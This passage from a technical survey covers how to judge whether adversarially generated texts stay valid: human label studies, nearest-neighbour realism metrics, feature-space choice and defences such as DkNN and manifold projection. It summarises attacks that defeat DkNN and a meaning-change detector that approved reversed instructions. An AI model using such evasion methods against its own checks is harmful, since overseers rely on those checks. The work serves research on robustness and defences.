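These judges would matter less for perturbation-based attacks if the perturbed text always kept its source's label. Early evidence suggested it usually did. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had people label adversarial versions of 100 film reviews and 100 entailment examples along with the originals, and most of the labels matched. *LimeAttack* (2023) reports a similar result for 200 film reviews with two judges each.

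Later studies covered more attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine, and Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 texts from twelve attacks. The table gives the share of perturbed texts that kept their label, though the studies did not all count this the same way. For Guo and colleagues, the figure is the volunteers' average accuracy.

| Study | Texts | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
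| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Film reviews | 92% |
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Entailment | 85% |
| *LimeAttack* | Film reviews | 76.7% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and business reviews, nine attacks | 71.9% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Film reviews and climate tweets | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Abusive comments | 80.7% to 81.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Short film reviews, five attacks | 62.8% to 70.4% |
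| Guo and colleagues | Long film reviews, five attacks | 64.4% to 90.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Toxic comments, before filtering | 88.5% |

The 75% validity that Ren and colleagues report for texts generated without a source is well within this range. Their check was small and they ran it themselves, so it does not prove that a good generator is as reliable as a source text. But the advantage of having a source is smaller than one might expect.

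The attacks caused only some of the losses in the table. People disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.2% of the unaltered reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points lost. In *LimeAttack*, people labelled 81.2% of the originals correctly, so the attack accounts for a loss of only 4.5 points. The sentiment figures from Asthana and colleagues are low partly because the scoring was strict. Workers rated each text from 1 to 5, and a positive or negative text with a median rating of exactly 3 counted as having lost its label.

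The share of correct labels also depended on the attack. Among the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, it ranged from 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest the new words, to 87.5% for IGA, which uses an evolutionary search. With only two labels to choose from, 55.4% is barely better than guessing. TextFooler reached 85.9%, fairly close to the figure in the paper that introduced it. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative, so this result is consistent with the low ratings for meaning that Morris and colleagues found.

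The wording of the question also affects the results. Morris and colleagues warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", since they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked people directly whether a replacement word preserved the meaning, and they tended to say it did not.

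Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether the resulting text was valid. Their texts had at most 50 words and all concerned sentiment, so longer or more formal texts may behave differently. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks", and the detector correctly called the result harmless.

Invalid texts inflate an attack's success rate. With a limit of 100 queries per review, the attack by Guo and colleagues changed BERT's answer on 93.6% of short film reviews, and volunteers correctly labelled 70.4% of a sample of the successful adversarial texts. Because the volunteers read only successful attacks, the two rates can be multiplied. If the sample is representative, the attack produced genuine errors on about 66% of the reviews.

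A small distance from a real example does not guarantee a valid test case, even for images, where distance should be most informative. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people could not correctly classify about 10% of perturbed images. Removing the invalid images from the test raised a leading network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so the original score had counted some invalid images as the network's errors.

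Training a model to attack can make its text less valid. In a small human check by Roth and colleagues on sentences from financial news, the original paraphrasing model kept the correct label every time. After they trained it to mislead a classifier, it succeeded about eight times as often, but only 59% of its adversarial paraphrases kept the label. The most successful rival attack kept it 50% of the time. They add that such rates vary considerably between papers, mainly because there is no standard way to measure them.

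## Measuring how close generated texts lie to real ones

A vote among the nearest real texts means little if those texts are far from the generated one. But a distance in the feature space is hard to interpret on its own. If a reference set has thousands of reviews of romantic comedies and ten of silent films, a distance of 2 may be large among the romantic comedies and small among the silent films. Researchers who evaluate image generators therefore measure distance relative to the spacing of the real examples, and this method also works on text vectors.

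### A ball around each real text

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) draws a ball around every real example. The ball's radius is the distance to the example's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real examples, so with $k = 3$ the ball just reaches the third nearest. The balls are therefore smaller where real examples are closer together. A generated example counts as realistic if it lies inside at least one ball.

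Let $r_1, \dots, r_N$ be the vectors of the real texts, $g_1, \dots, g_M$ those of the generated texts, and $B_i$ the ball around $r_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated texts that lie in at least one ball:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,g_j \text{ lies in at least one } B_i\,].$$

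Recall swaps the roles of the two sets. Each generated text is surrounded by a ball whose radius depends on the other generated texts, and recall is the share of real texts that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is meant to measure how realistic the generated texts are, and recall how much of the variety of real texts they cover. A generator that kept writing slight variants of one ordinary review would have high precision and very low recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this pattern in StyleGAN, which generates faces, when they moved all its latent vectors to their average. As they loosened this restriction, recall rose and precision fell.

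A larger $k$ makes every ball bigger and raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images because the scores then rarely saturated at 0 or 1.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, object that a single outlier can distort both scores. A real text unlike all the others has a huge ball, and any generated text that falls into it counts fully towards precision. Recall has the same weakness in reverse, since generators produce many odd texts, whose large balls can take in real texts that the generator never comes close to imitating. Naeem and colleagues replace precision with density, which counts how many balls each generated text lies in, and recall with coverage, the share of real texts whose own ball contains a generated text:

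$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g_j \in B_i\,]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,B_i \text{ contains at least one } g_j\,].$$

With $k = 5$, a text that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1 to the sum for precision but 0.2 to the sum for density. Coverage uses only balls around real texts, which include fewer outliers than generated texts do.

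### The scores of a perfect generator

If the generated texts come from the same distribution as the real ones, the expected density is 1. If we rank the distances from one real text to the other $N-1$ real texts and to one generated text, the generated text is equally likely to have any of the $N$ ranks. It is therefore among the $k$ nearest, and so inside the real text's ball, with probability $k/N$. Adding this over the $N$ balls and dividing by $k$ gives an expected density of 1. But density has no upper limit, because a generator can place all its texts where many balls overlap.

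Expected coverage is below 1 even for a perfect generator. A ball contains no generated texts if the $k$ texts nearest to its centre are all real. With large sets of equal size, each of these texts is real about half the time, so the expected coverage is about $1 - 1/2^k$. That is 0.5 for $k = 1$, 0.94 for $k = 4$ and 0.97 for $k = 5$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated examples, which puts the expected value above their target of 0.95. Expected precision and recall have no comparably simple formula, so it is harder to know what a perfect generator would score on them.

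A density of 1 does not prove that a generator is good. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) shows that density approaches 1 for almost any generator as the samples grow, if $k$ grows with them. The number of generated texts in a ball, relative to the number of real ones, estimates how much more common generated texts are than real ones in that region. Density averages this ratio over the real texts. Regions with many real texts have lower ratios but count more often in the average. These effects cancel, leaving the total probability of the generated texts, which is always 1. The argument assumes that generated texts only occur where real ones can too, so a generator that wrote only gibberish would still score lower. Fox and colleagues accept density for comparing generators on samples of the same size.

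### Four real texts and two generated ones

A small example with $k = 1$ shows what these averages can hide. Suppose three real texts lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an outlier lies at (6, 0). Each of the first three is at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour. The outlier's nearest neighbour is the text at (1, 0), so the outlier's ball has a radius of 5.

A generator produces two texts, one at (0.4, 0.3) and one at (3, 0). The first is 0.5, 0.67 and 0.81 away from the three clustered texts, so it lies in all three of their balls. It is 5.6 away from the outlier, just outside the outlier's ball. The second is at least 2 away from every clustered text but 3 away from the outlier, so it lies only in the outlier's ball.

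Precision is 1, because both generated texts lie in a ball. Density is (3 + 1)/2, or 2. Coverage is 1, because no ball is empty. Two fresh real texts would have an expected density of 1 and an expected coverage of only 0.4 in a set this small. The generator therefore appears excellent, although one of its two texts is in empty space, far from any typical example.

Recall is 0.75 because the balls around the two generated texts contain the three clustered real texts but not the outlier. Each ball has a radius of 2.62, the distance between the two generated texts. The only score below 1 is therefore caused by the generator's failure to imitate the outlier, not by the doubtful text at (3, 0).

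The example makes density look worse than a larger $k$ would, because with $k$ at 1 a text in only one ball adds a full point. A larger $k$ would reduce that contribution, but a text in many balls could still offset a text in none when the scores are averaged.

### Scores for a single text

Someone checking adversarial texts usually needs to judge each one separately, because a single text can be an attack. Precision averages whether each generated text lies in a ball, and density averages how many balls it lies in, so both can be broken down by generated text. In the example, the density of 2 hides the difference between the counts of 3 and 1. Recall and coverage can't be broken down by generated text, because they are averages over the real texts.

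Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also define a realism score for one generated example. With $\rho_i$ for the radius of $B_i$, it is

$$R(g) = \max_i \frac{\rho_i}{\|g - r_i\|}.$$

The score is at least 1 if $g$ lies in a ball, and it rises as $g$ gets closer to the centre of one. This formula alone gives the text at (0.4, 0.3) a score of 2 and the text at (3, 0) a score of 1.67, which is far too high for the second text. In a large sample, few examples land in an outlier's ball, but those that do can get very inaccurate scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore leave out the half of the balls with the largest radii. Without the outlier's ball, the score of the text at (3, 0) falls to 0.5 or less, while the other text stays above 1. However, good but unusual examples may also fall below 1.

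The rarity score, from Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, is meant for finding such unusual examples. It is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the generated example:

$$\text{rarity}(g) = \min_{i:\, g \in B_i} \rho_i.$$

A small radius means that real examples are crowded nearby. Taking the smallest ball prevents a typical example from looking rare only because it also lies in an outlier's ball. An example outside every ball has no rarity score, because there is no evidence that it is realistic. When Han and colleagues ranked generated faces this way, plain portraits scored lowest and faces with fancy hats or colourful make-up scored highest.

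| Generated text | Balls that contain it | Realism, all balls | Realism, large balls left out | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | 3 | 2 | above 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 1.67 | 0.5 or less | 5 |

A tester might want texts with high rarity, since a classifier is more likely to fail on kinds of text it has seldom seen. But the score of 5 in the example depends entirely on one outlier, which could be a corrupted entry in the dataset. A high rarity score is therefore a reason to have someone read the text. Han and colleagues tested the score only on images, and with $k = 3$, a sizeable minority of the generated images (under 30%) lay outside every ball.

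### Applying the measures to language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, transferred precision and recall from images to text. They take equal numbers of real and generated texts and encode them with the last layer of GPT-2 Large, an older language model. They then apply principal component analysis to all the vectors together to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and keep enough directions to retain 90% of the variance. Having fewer dimensions and less noise makes the nearest neighbours more reliable. They use the balls and the two formulas of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, with $k = 4$.

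To choose the sample size, Le Bronnec and colleagues had Llama-2 7B Chat continue the openings of web articles and computed the scores on 100 to 10,000 texts. The scores stabilized once the sample reached about 3,000 texts, and they used 4,000 in later experiments. Drawing a different set of real reference texts changed precision by about 0.024 (one standard deviation), while drawing new generated texts changed it by only about 0.005. They recommend using the same reference texts for every model in a comparison.

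An experiment with news articles confirmed that precision and recall separate different faults. The reference set contained articles on world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, so its topics were too narrow. Another added business and technology, so some of its topics were wrong. Precision and recall distinguished the two test sets, while MAUVE, an earlier measure that summarises the comparison in one number, scored them almost the same.

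The main finding was that chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, produced texts with higher precision and lower recall than the models they started from. Larger models had higher recall. When Le Bronnec and colleagues asked for short biographies in the style of Wikipedia and put real ones into the prompt, precision rose with the number of examples, and the chat models also regained much of their lost variety, up to a point. A tester who simply asks a chat model for negative reviews can therefore expect believable texts from a narrow range. Putting real examples in the prompt, as Ng and colleagues did for their hate-speech tests, should make the texts more believable and more varied.

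The reference set can also be text from another model. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared models with each other on 50 creative writing tasks. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, so nearly everything Mistral wrote resembled something Llama wrote, while a smaller share of Llama's texts resembled something Mistral wrote. These scores measure only how much the two models' outputs overlap, so they would also be high if both models wrote the same kind of bad review.

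There is still little evidence that precision tracks quality in text. Le Bronnec and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the biographies in place of people. Its ratings rose with precision, but they left the chat models out of that comparison because GPT-3.5 rated all of them highly. They call for a more thorough comparison with human judgement.

### Later choices of settings

Later studies of text have largely kept these settings. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-2 Large and $k = 4$ on stories, but with 2,000 texts, fewer than the 3,000 at which the scores had stabilized. Its scores can rank models on samples of equal size but should not be compared with scores from larger samples.

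*SOL* (2026), which proposes a different measure of the gap between two collections of text, also reports precision, recall and coverage, again with $k = 4$. It compares two ways of sampling text from the same language model, using 5,000 generated texts for each and 5,000 real ones. The better method raised precision from 77.5% to 80.0%, recall from 62.6% to 69.3% and coverage from 74.1% to 76.1%, and all three rose in each of three repetitions. A perfect generator would have an expected coverage of about 94% at these settings, not 100%, so the better method falls about 18 percentage points short.

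*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) proposes two alternatives to nearest-neighbour precision and recall. Precision treats a text just outside the balls the same as one far away, whereas the new fidelity score depends on how far the generated texts lie from the region of the real ones. The new diversity score compares how often each kind of text occurs, while recall, as originally defined, measures only whether it occurs. A generator that wrote 99 positive reviews for every negative one could therefore in theory have perfect recall. The paper finds that the nearest-neighbour version does respond to such imbalances in practice, because the size of the balls depends on how densely the texts lie. The new scores do not yet seem to have displaced the nearest-neighbour measures.

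### Failures on simple tests

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data for which the right answer was known. Each pair has one measure of fidelity (how realistic the generated data are) and one of diversity. Every measure failed many of the tests, and Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current ones are flawed. The table shows how many criteria the four measures defined above met. "Basic behaviour" means, for example, that the score falls when the generated data move away from the real data. "Limits" means that the score gets close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases where it should.

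| Measure | Basic behaviour (of 14) | Limits (of 13) | Other criteria (of 3) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Density | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

Density met more criteria than any of the other eleven measures. But this count gives every criterion equal weight, including those that don't matter for text, such as whether a measure distinguishes whole numbers from decimals.

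The most worrying result for adversarial text comes from a test in which the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others. All twelve measures failed to respond properly to the difference, probably because a single dimension adds little to the total distance. For example, shifting one entry of a random 100-entry Gaussian vector by 3, a large change for that entry, increases its typical distance from another such vector by only 2%, from about 14.1 to about 14.5. For the same reason, a positive and a negative review of the same film can be near neighbours if an encoder stores sentiment in a few of its hundreds of numbers. Räisä and colleagues suspect that better measures will have to move beyond Euclidean distance.

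Sample size was also a problem. In one test, the real and generated data filled two cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, so the correct score was 0.2. None of the measures came close to it, and none had stabilized by 1,000 data points. Many scores still depended on the amount of data at around 10,000. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that scores leveled off at 3,000 texts, which is reassuring for comparisons between language models on their task. But a stable score can still be wrong, and scores may level off later with other texts or another encoder.

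Outliers distorted precision and recall, as Naeem and colleagues had warned. Density and coverage gave sensible results with an outlier present, but density did not stay within its expected limits. In some tests with many dimensions, it rose to about 200, whereas identical data would have scored about 1.

Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the measures to judge whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another. They acknowledge the objection that artificial data are unrealistic, but reply that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a persuasive warning, but it does not show how often the measures fail on text, because the tests included no text. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful to someone who knows its flaws.

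So a tester has to rely on comparisons. For example, the tester could take all the negative reviews from one generator and compare the ball counts of those the target classifier mislabels with the counts of those it gets right. If the mislabelled reviews lie in far fewer balls, the attack may be succeeding mainly with texts that no reviewer would write. Both groups are measured with the same encoder and reference set, so many of the faults in these should cancel out.

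### Clipping the balls

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, try to produce scores that are meaningful on their own. Clipped density changes density in three ways. It shrinks any ball whose radius is above the median to the median radius, so an outlier no longer has a huge ball. It limits the contribution of each generated text to 1, so that texts in many balls can't make up for texts in none. If $c_j$ is the number of balls that still contain $g_j$ after the shrinking, the score before the final adjustment is

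$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min(c_j/k,\ 1).$$

The final adjustment divides this by the score the real texts get when each is compared with all the others, and caps the result at 1.

In the example with four real texts, the median radius is 1, so the radius of the outlier's ball shrinks from 5 to 1. The ball no longer contains the text at (3, 0), which now contributes 0. The text at (0.4, 0.3) is still in three balls but contributes only 1, so the average is 0.5. The real texts score 0.75 because the three clustered ones each lie in another real text's ball and the outlier does not. Dividing by this score raises the clipped density from 0.5 to about 0.67, compared with a density of 2.

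Ordinary coverage counts a real text as fully covered once a single generated text is in its ball, even if $k$ is 5 and the ball contains five real neighbours. Clipped coverage gives such a ball a fifth of a point, and a full point only if it contains at least five generated texts. Salvy and colleagues then calculate the expected score when a given share of the generated data is useless, and use this to convert the result, so that a set that is 30% noise and otherwise perfect should score about 0.7.

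Clipped coverage does not shrink the large balls. Each ball contains the same number of real neighbours whatever its size, so a good generator should put about the same number of texts into each. Clipped coverage therefore does not fix the small example. With $k = 1$, one generated text is enough to fill a ball, so the uncorrected score is still 1.

In tests on small photographs, Salvy and colleagues replaced more and more of the generated images with noise, and clipped coverage was the only coverage measure that fell linearly. They also traced one image generator's density score of 2.47 to outliers among the real images. Their measures also did well on the artificial tests of Räisä and colleagues, although Salvy and colleagues ran those tests themselves.

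The best generators had a calibrated score of about 0.4 on the photographs, which Salvy and colleagues describe as equivalent to 40% good images and 60% bad ones. This doesn't mean that 60% of the images are bad, because a set in which every image is slightly off could have the same score as a mixture of perfect images and noise. Most of their tests used images, with some on artificial data and music, so the calibration still needs testing on text. Clipping a ball also doesn't change the distances between vectors, so it offers no obvious remedy when a difference in sentiment hardly affects those distances.

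### Wrong labels and copied texts

None of the formulas for precision, recall, density and coverage uses labels. A generator that produced realistic positive or negative reviews at random, regardless of the instruction, would get the same scores as one that always produced the requested kind. Half of the first generator's intended labels would be wrong, so a high score can't replace checking whether each text is valid.

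A partial remedy is to restrict the reference set to real texts with the intended label. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for images, computing separate scores for classes such as lemons and broccoli. A positive review that was supposed to be negative would then count as realistic only if it lay in the ball of a real negative review. This works if the encoder separates the two classes. Where they overlap, the text may lie in balls of both kinds. The vote among its neighbours is then a better way to check its label, because it compares the two labels directly.

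Copying can inflate the scores even when all the labels are right. A generator that memorises the reference set and reproduces every text in it once has precision, recall and coverage of 1. Each ball contains its own centre and $k$ neighbours, so density is $(k+1)/k$, or 1.2 for $k = 5$. The copies score higher than fresh real texts, which for the same $k$ have an expected density of 1 and coverage of 0.97.

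Using real texts that the generator did not train on, as *SOL* does, removes this advantage. But copies of the training texts would still score about as well as new human writing, because they are human writing. Salvy and colleagues say that their measures do not detect memorisation either, and point to separate tests for it. For text, the 4-gram comparison that Ren and colleagues used is a simple test of this kind, but it may miss a close paraphrase.

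A near-copy also blurs the line between adversarial text generated from scratch and text made by perturbing a real example. If a generator reproduces a training review with two words changed and the classifier mislabels it, the result is much the same as a perturbation-based attack with the review as its unacknowledged source. If a generated text is unusually close to one real text, relative to the distance between that real text and its neighbours, a tester should read the two side by side.

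## Which feature space the comparison should use

A generated review can be close to real reviews in one feature space and far from them in another. A tester can measure the distance by counting the words that two texts share, or by comparing vectors from the generator's latent space, the target classifier's hidden layers or a separate sentence encoder. The choice of method can change which real reviews are nearest, and so change the verdict on the generated review's label.

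### Shared words and latent vectors

Word overlap is the simplest measure. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in either. Texts are close if they use the same vocabulary, so the index is good at finding copies. But it is a poor guide to labels, as four invented pairs show.

| Pair | Same sentiment? | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| "I would watch this film again." / "I would not watch this film again." | no | 0.86 |
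| "The film is better than the book." / "The book is better than the film." | no | 1 |
| "What a treat, three hours of Mozart." / "What a treat, three hours of fog." | no (the second is sarcastic) | 0.75 |
| "The acting is wooden." / "My soup arrived cold." | yes | 0 |

The pairs with opposite labels share most or all of their words, and the pair with the same label shares none.

In the generator's latent space, two texts are close if the generator produces them from similar vectors. Zhao and colleagues' attack relied on this distance, which does not guarantee similar meanings. The distance also can't measure the realism of a text generated from scratch, because the attacker draws the latent vector at random from a Gaussian, and the vector is typical of that space whether the decoder turns it into a good review or nonsense. Running the text back through a VAE's encoder may not help, because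 training pulls the encoder's vectors towards the same Gaussian.

### Why the target's own features confirm its mistakes

In the target classifier's hidden layers, two texts are close if the classifier processes them similarly. This feature space is attractive for sentiment because the later layers are trained to separate positive reviews from negative ones, whatever their topic. But when the classifier mislabels an adversarial text, these layers probably also place it near real reviews with the wrong sentiment.

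Suppose the last hidden layer gives a text $x$ the vector $e(x)$, and the classifier answers "positive" if $w \cdot e(x) + b > 0$. The boundary between the two answers is then flat, and the distance from $e(x)$ to it is

$$m(x) = \frac{|w \cdot e(x) + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Any reference text less than $m(x)$ from $x$ is on the same side of the boundary, so the classifier gives it the same label as $x$. If the reference set is the classifier's training data, those labels are probably nearly all correct. When the classifier calls a negative review positive and the five nearest reference texts are all within $m(x)$, it calls those five positive too, and most or all of them are. The vote is then positive, matching the classifier's mistake, and the tester discards an adversarial text as a generator error. This is most likely to happen when the classifier is confident, because $m(x)$ is then large.

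Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, observed this pattern in images. They altered handwritten digits until a classifier got them wrong, then looked up each digit's neighbours among the training images. In the final layer, almost every neighbour belonged to the wrong class.

A label check therefore needs vectors from a model other than the target. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a mathematical treatment of paraphrase attacks, likewise uses one embedding model as the target and another to measure whether the meaning has changed.

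### Disagreement between layers as a warning sign

In the first layer, most neighbours of Sitawarin and Wagner's altered digits still belonged to the correct class. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already proposed using such disagreement between layers to detect adversarial inputs. They reason that if a network gets an input wrong, one of its layers must have moved it away from examples of the right class and towards those of the wrong one.

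Their method, DkNN, leaves the trained network unchanged. It stores the vectors that every layer produces for the training examples, and finds the 75 training examples nearest to a new input $x$ in each layer. For each possible label $j$, it then counts the neighbours that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} |\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j\}|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels in layer $\lambda$. To find out what counts as a high score, the method computes the same score for a calibration set of several hundred held-out examples, using their true labels. The support for label $j$ is the share of calibration examples that score at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$. DkNN predicts the label with the most support and calls that support the prediction's credibility.

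Suppose a text classifier has four layers, and 240 of a review's 300 neighbours across those layers are negative. The score is 60 for "negative" and 240 for "positive". If only 45 of 750 calibration reviews score 60 or more, and none scores 240, DkNN predicts "negative" with a credibility of 0.06. The label has a clear majority, but real reviews usually have much more uniform neighbours, so the review needs a closer look.

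Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. On ordinary images, it was about as accurate as the plain network. On adversarial digits, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only from 0.7% to 16.8% against the Basic Iterative Method, which they suggest adds real features of the wrong class. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility. On pictures of letters, which belong to none of the digit classes, the method's average credibility was 6%, while the plain network's average confidence was 33%.

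Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed for DkNN. It alters an image until its first-layer vector resembles that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers, but many of the altered images were ambiguous to people as well.

Sitawarin and Wagner found a stronger attack. They replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a training example is among the nearest 75, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth function of distance. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, their attack cut DkNN's accuracy on digits from 98.8% to 17.4%, while Papernot and McDaniel's attack left it at 88.9%. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 would still let through 28% of the successful adversarial images and lower accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%. *AdvKnn* (2019) later introduced another attack of this kind.

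These attacks matter less to a tester who uses DkNN once, on texts that nobody optimised against it, than to one who trains a generator to pass the check. There is also less evidence about DkNN on text. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applied it to text classifiers on six tasks without losing accuracy, but used it to explain predictions. If the early layers of a text classifier mostly reflect vocabulary, a sarcastic review could have positive neighbours in every layer, and DkNN would not flag it.

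### Sentence encoders and reversed meanings

An independent sentence encoder does not share the target's weights, so it won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Texts that are close together in the encoder's feature space should have similar content, but often they have only similar wording.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated meaning from wording in a test of nine encoder configurations. Each original text had variants that kept or reversed its meaning, in similar or different words. Frias reports AUROC, which here is the probability that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine similarity than a pair with opposite meanings. Guessing would give 0.5.

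People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly all the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while a faithful restatement had only 0.06. In 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any restatement did to its own, giving an AUROC of 0. The AUROC was at most 0.04 in the other five.

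With word overlap held equal, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at distinguishing complete reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. So some current encoders can detect a reversal, but a large difference in wording can hide it.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar in the text encoder of a model that handles pictures and text. Adding "not" moved a phrase's vector by 31% of its length, in much the same direction for different phrases. If the length stays the same, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still about 0.95, so cosine similarity gives the negation little weight even though the vector encodes it.

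Frias also audited a working system meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. It missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". The system gave that pair a similarity of 0.96 and raised an alarm only below 0.60. Changes to quantities, and from "must" to "should", were even harder to separate from faithful rewrites than negations were. Replacing the encoder with one of the two best did not solve the problem. The corpora were small, came from one project and contained no film reviews, so the exact rates may not carry over.

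Other recent papers also find that encoders handle negation poorly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 gave a reference answer and its negation a very high similarity score. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls the problem "negation blindness" and adds a small component to the encoder to reduce it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. This improved how they handled negation, but the larger language models trained this way did worse on some other tests.

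The damage to a neighbours' vote depends on the reference set. Two real reviews rarely differ by a single "not", so an ordinary review's neighbours may well have the right label. The risk is greatest when a generator copies most of a real review and changes the decisive word. The nearest neighbour is then probably the original review, which has the opposite label. That review would decide the vote with $k = 1$, but the other four neighbours could outvote it with $k = 5$.

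Frias's results also suggest that sentences with swapped roles, such as those about the film and the book, would have very similar representations in an encoder that follows wording closely. Sarcasm is a different problem, because a sarcastic review may use the same words as a sincere one, and readers can tell what it means only if they know about films or fog.

Whether the complaints about the actor and the soup should be close together depends on what the comparison is for. A vote on sentiment works better if all complaints are close together, whatever their topic. A check on realism needs complaints about different topics to be far apart, since a complaint about soup would be out of place among film reviews. A tester could therefore use a general encoder to judge realism and a sentiment-trained one for the vote, as long as its design and training data differ from the target's.

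### Do adversarial texts lie outside the region of real text?

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call this region the data manifold. A common explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie off the manifold, where the classifier has had no training data. If so, we should be able to detect them by comparing them with real examples.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images of letters. They made the images by shifting, stretching and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the manifold. When they made ordinary adversarial examples and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each one, they almost always found the original image, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

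They then searched for adversarial examples within the manifold by changing an image's latent vector and decoding the result. Such examples exist, but they were much harder to find. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues count an example only if the original label is still the most probable for the new image, which is close to the condition for $A_u$.

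With more training images, the classifier made fewer errors on ordinary test images and attacks within the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, the mistakes that any classifier makes on new data.

More recent work on images also supports the off-manifold account of ordinary attacks. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial images fall outside the region of clean ones in the feature space of a model for images and text. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of images a network assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set people would assign to it. It leaves language to future work but predicts that a vast number of gibberish texts could make a language model produce any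 given output.

In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) trained a GAN to produce vectors like those a language model assigns to real texts. They then sampled the GAN's outputs and measured the distance from a review's vector to the nearest one. IMDB reviews altered by BERT-Attack were farther away than the originals, but reviews with the same proportion of words replaced by random synonyms were not, so editing alone does not explain the distance.

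Their defence replaces a text's vector with the nearby GAN output before classifying it. On IMDB, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, under TextFooler from 1.0% to 66.8%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changed. It did not always beat other defences: for BERT on Yelp reviews under BERT-Attack, it reached 28.6%, while a rival method reached 43.8%. The attacks were standard ones, not adapted to the defence.

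Drawing more GAN outputs to choose from eventually made the defence slightly worse. Nguyen and Luu suspect that the search then finds vectors the GAN rarely produces, which match the input well but do not resemble real text. The type of GAN also mattered. Text vectors form separate clusters, but a basic GAN turns one continuous cloud of noise into one connected region, which includes the gaps between clusters. RoBERTa's accuracy under BERT-Attack was 2.9% with a basic GAN and 51.6% with one that could form separate regions. So being close to something a generator can produce is weaker evidence of realism than being close to real text.

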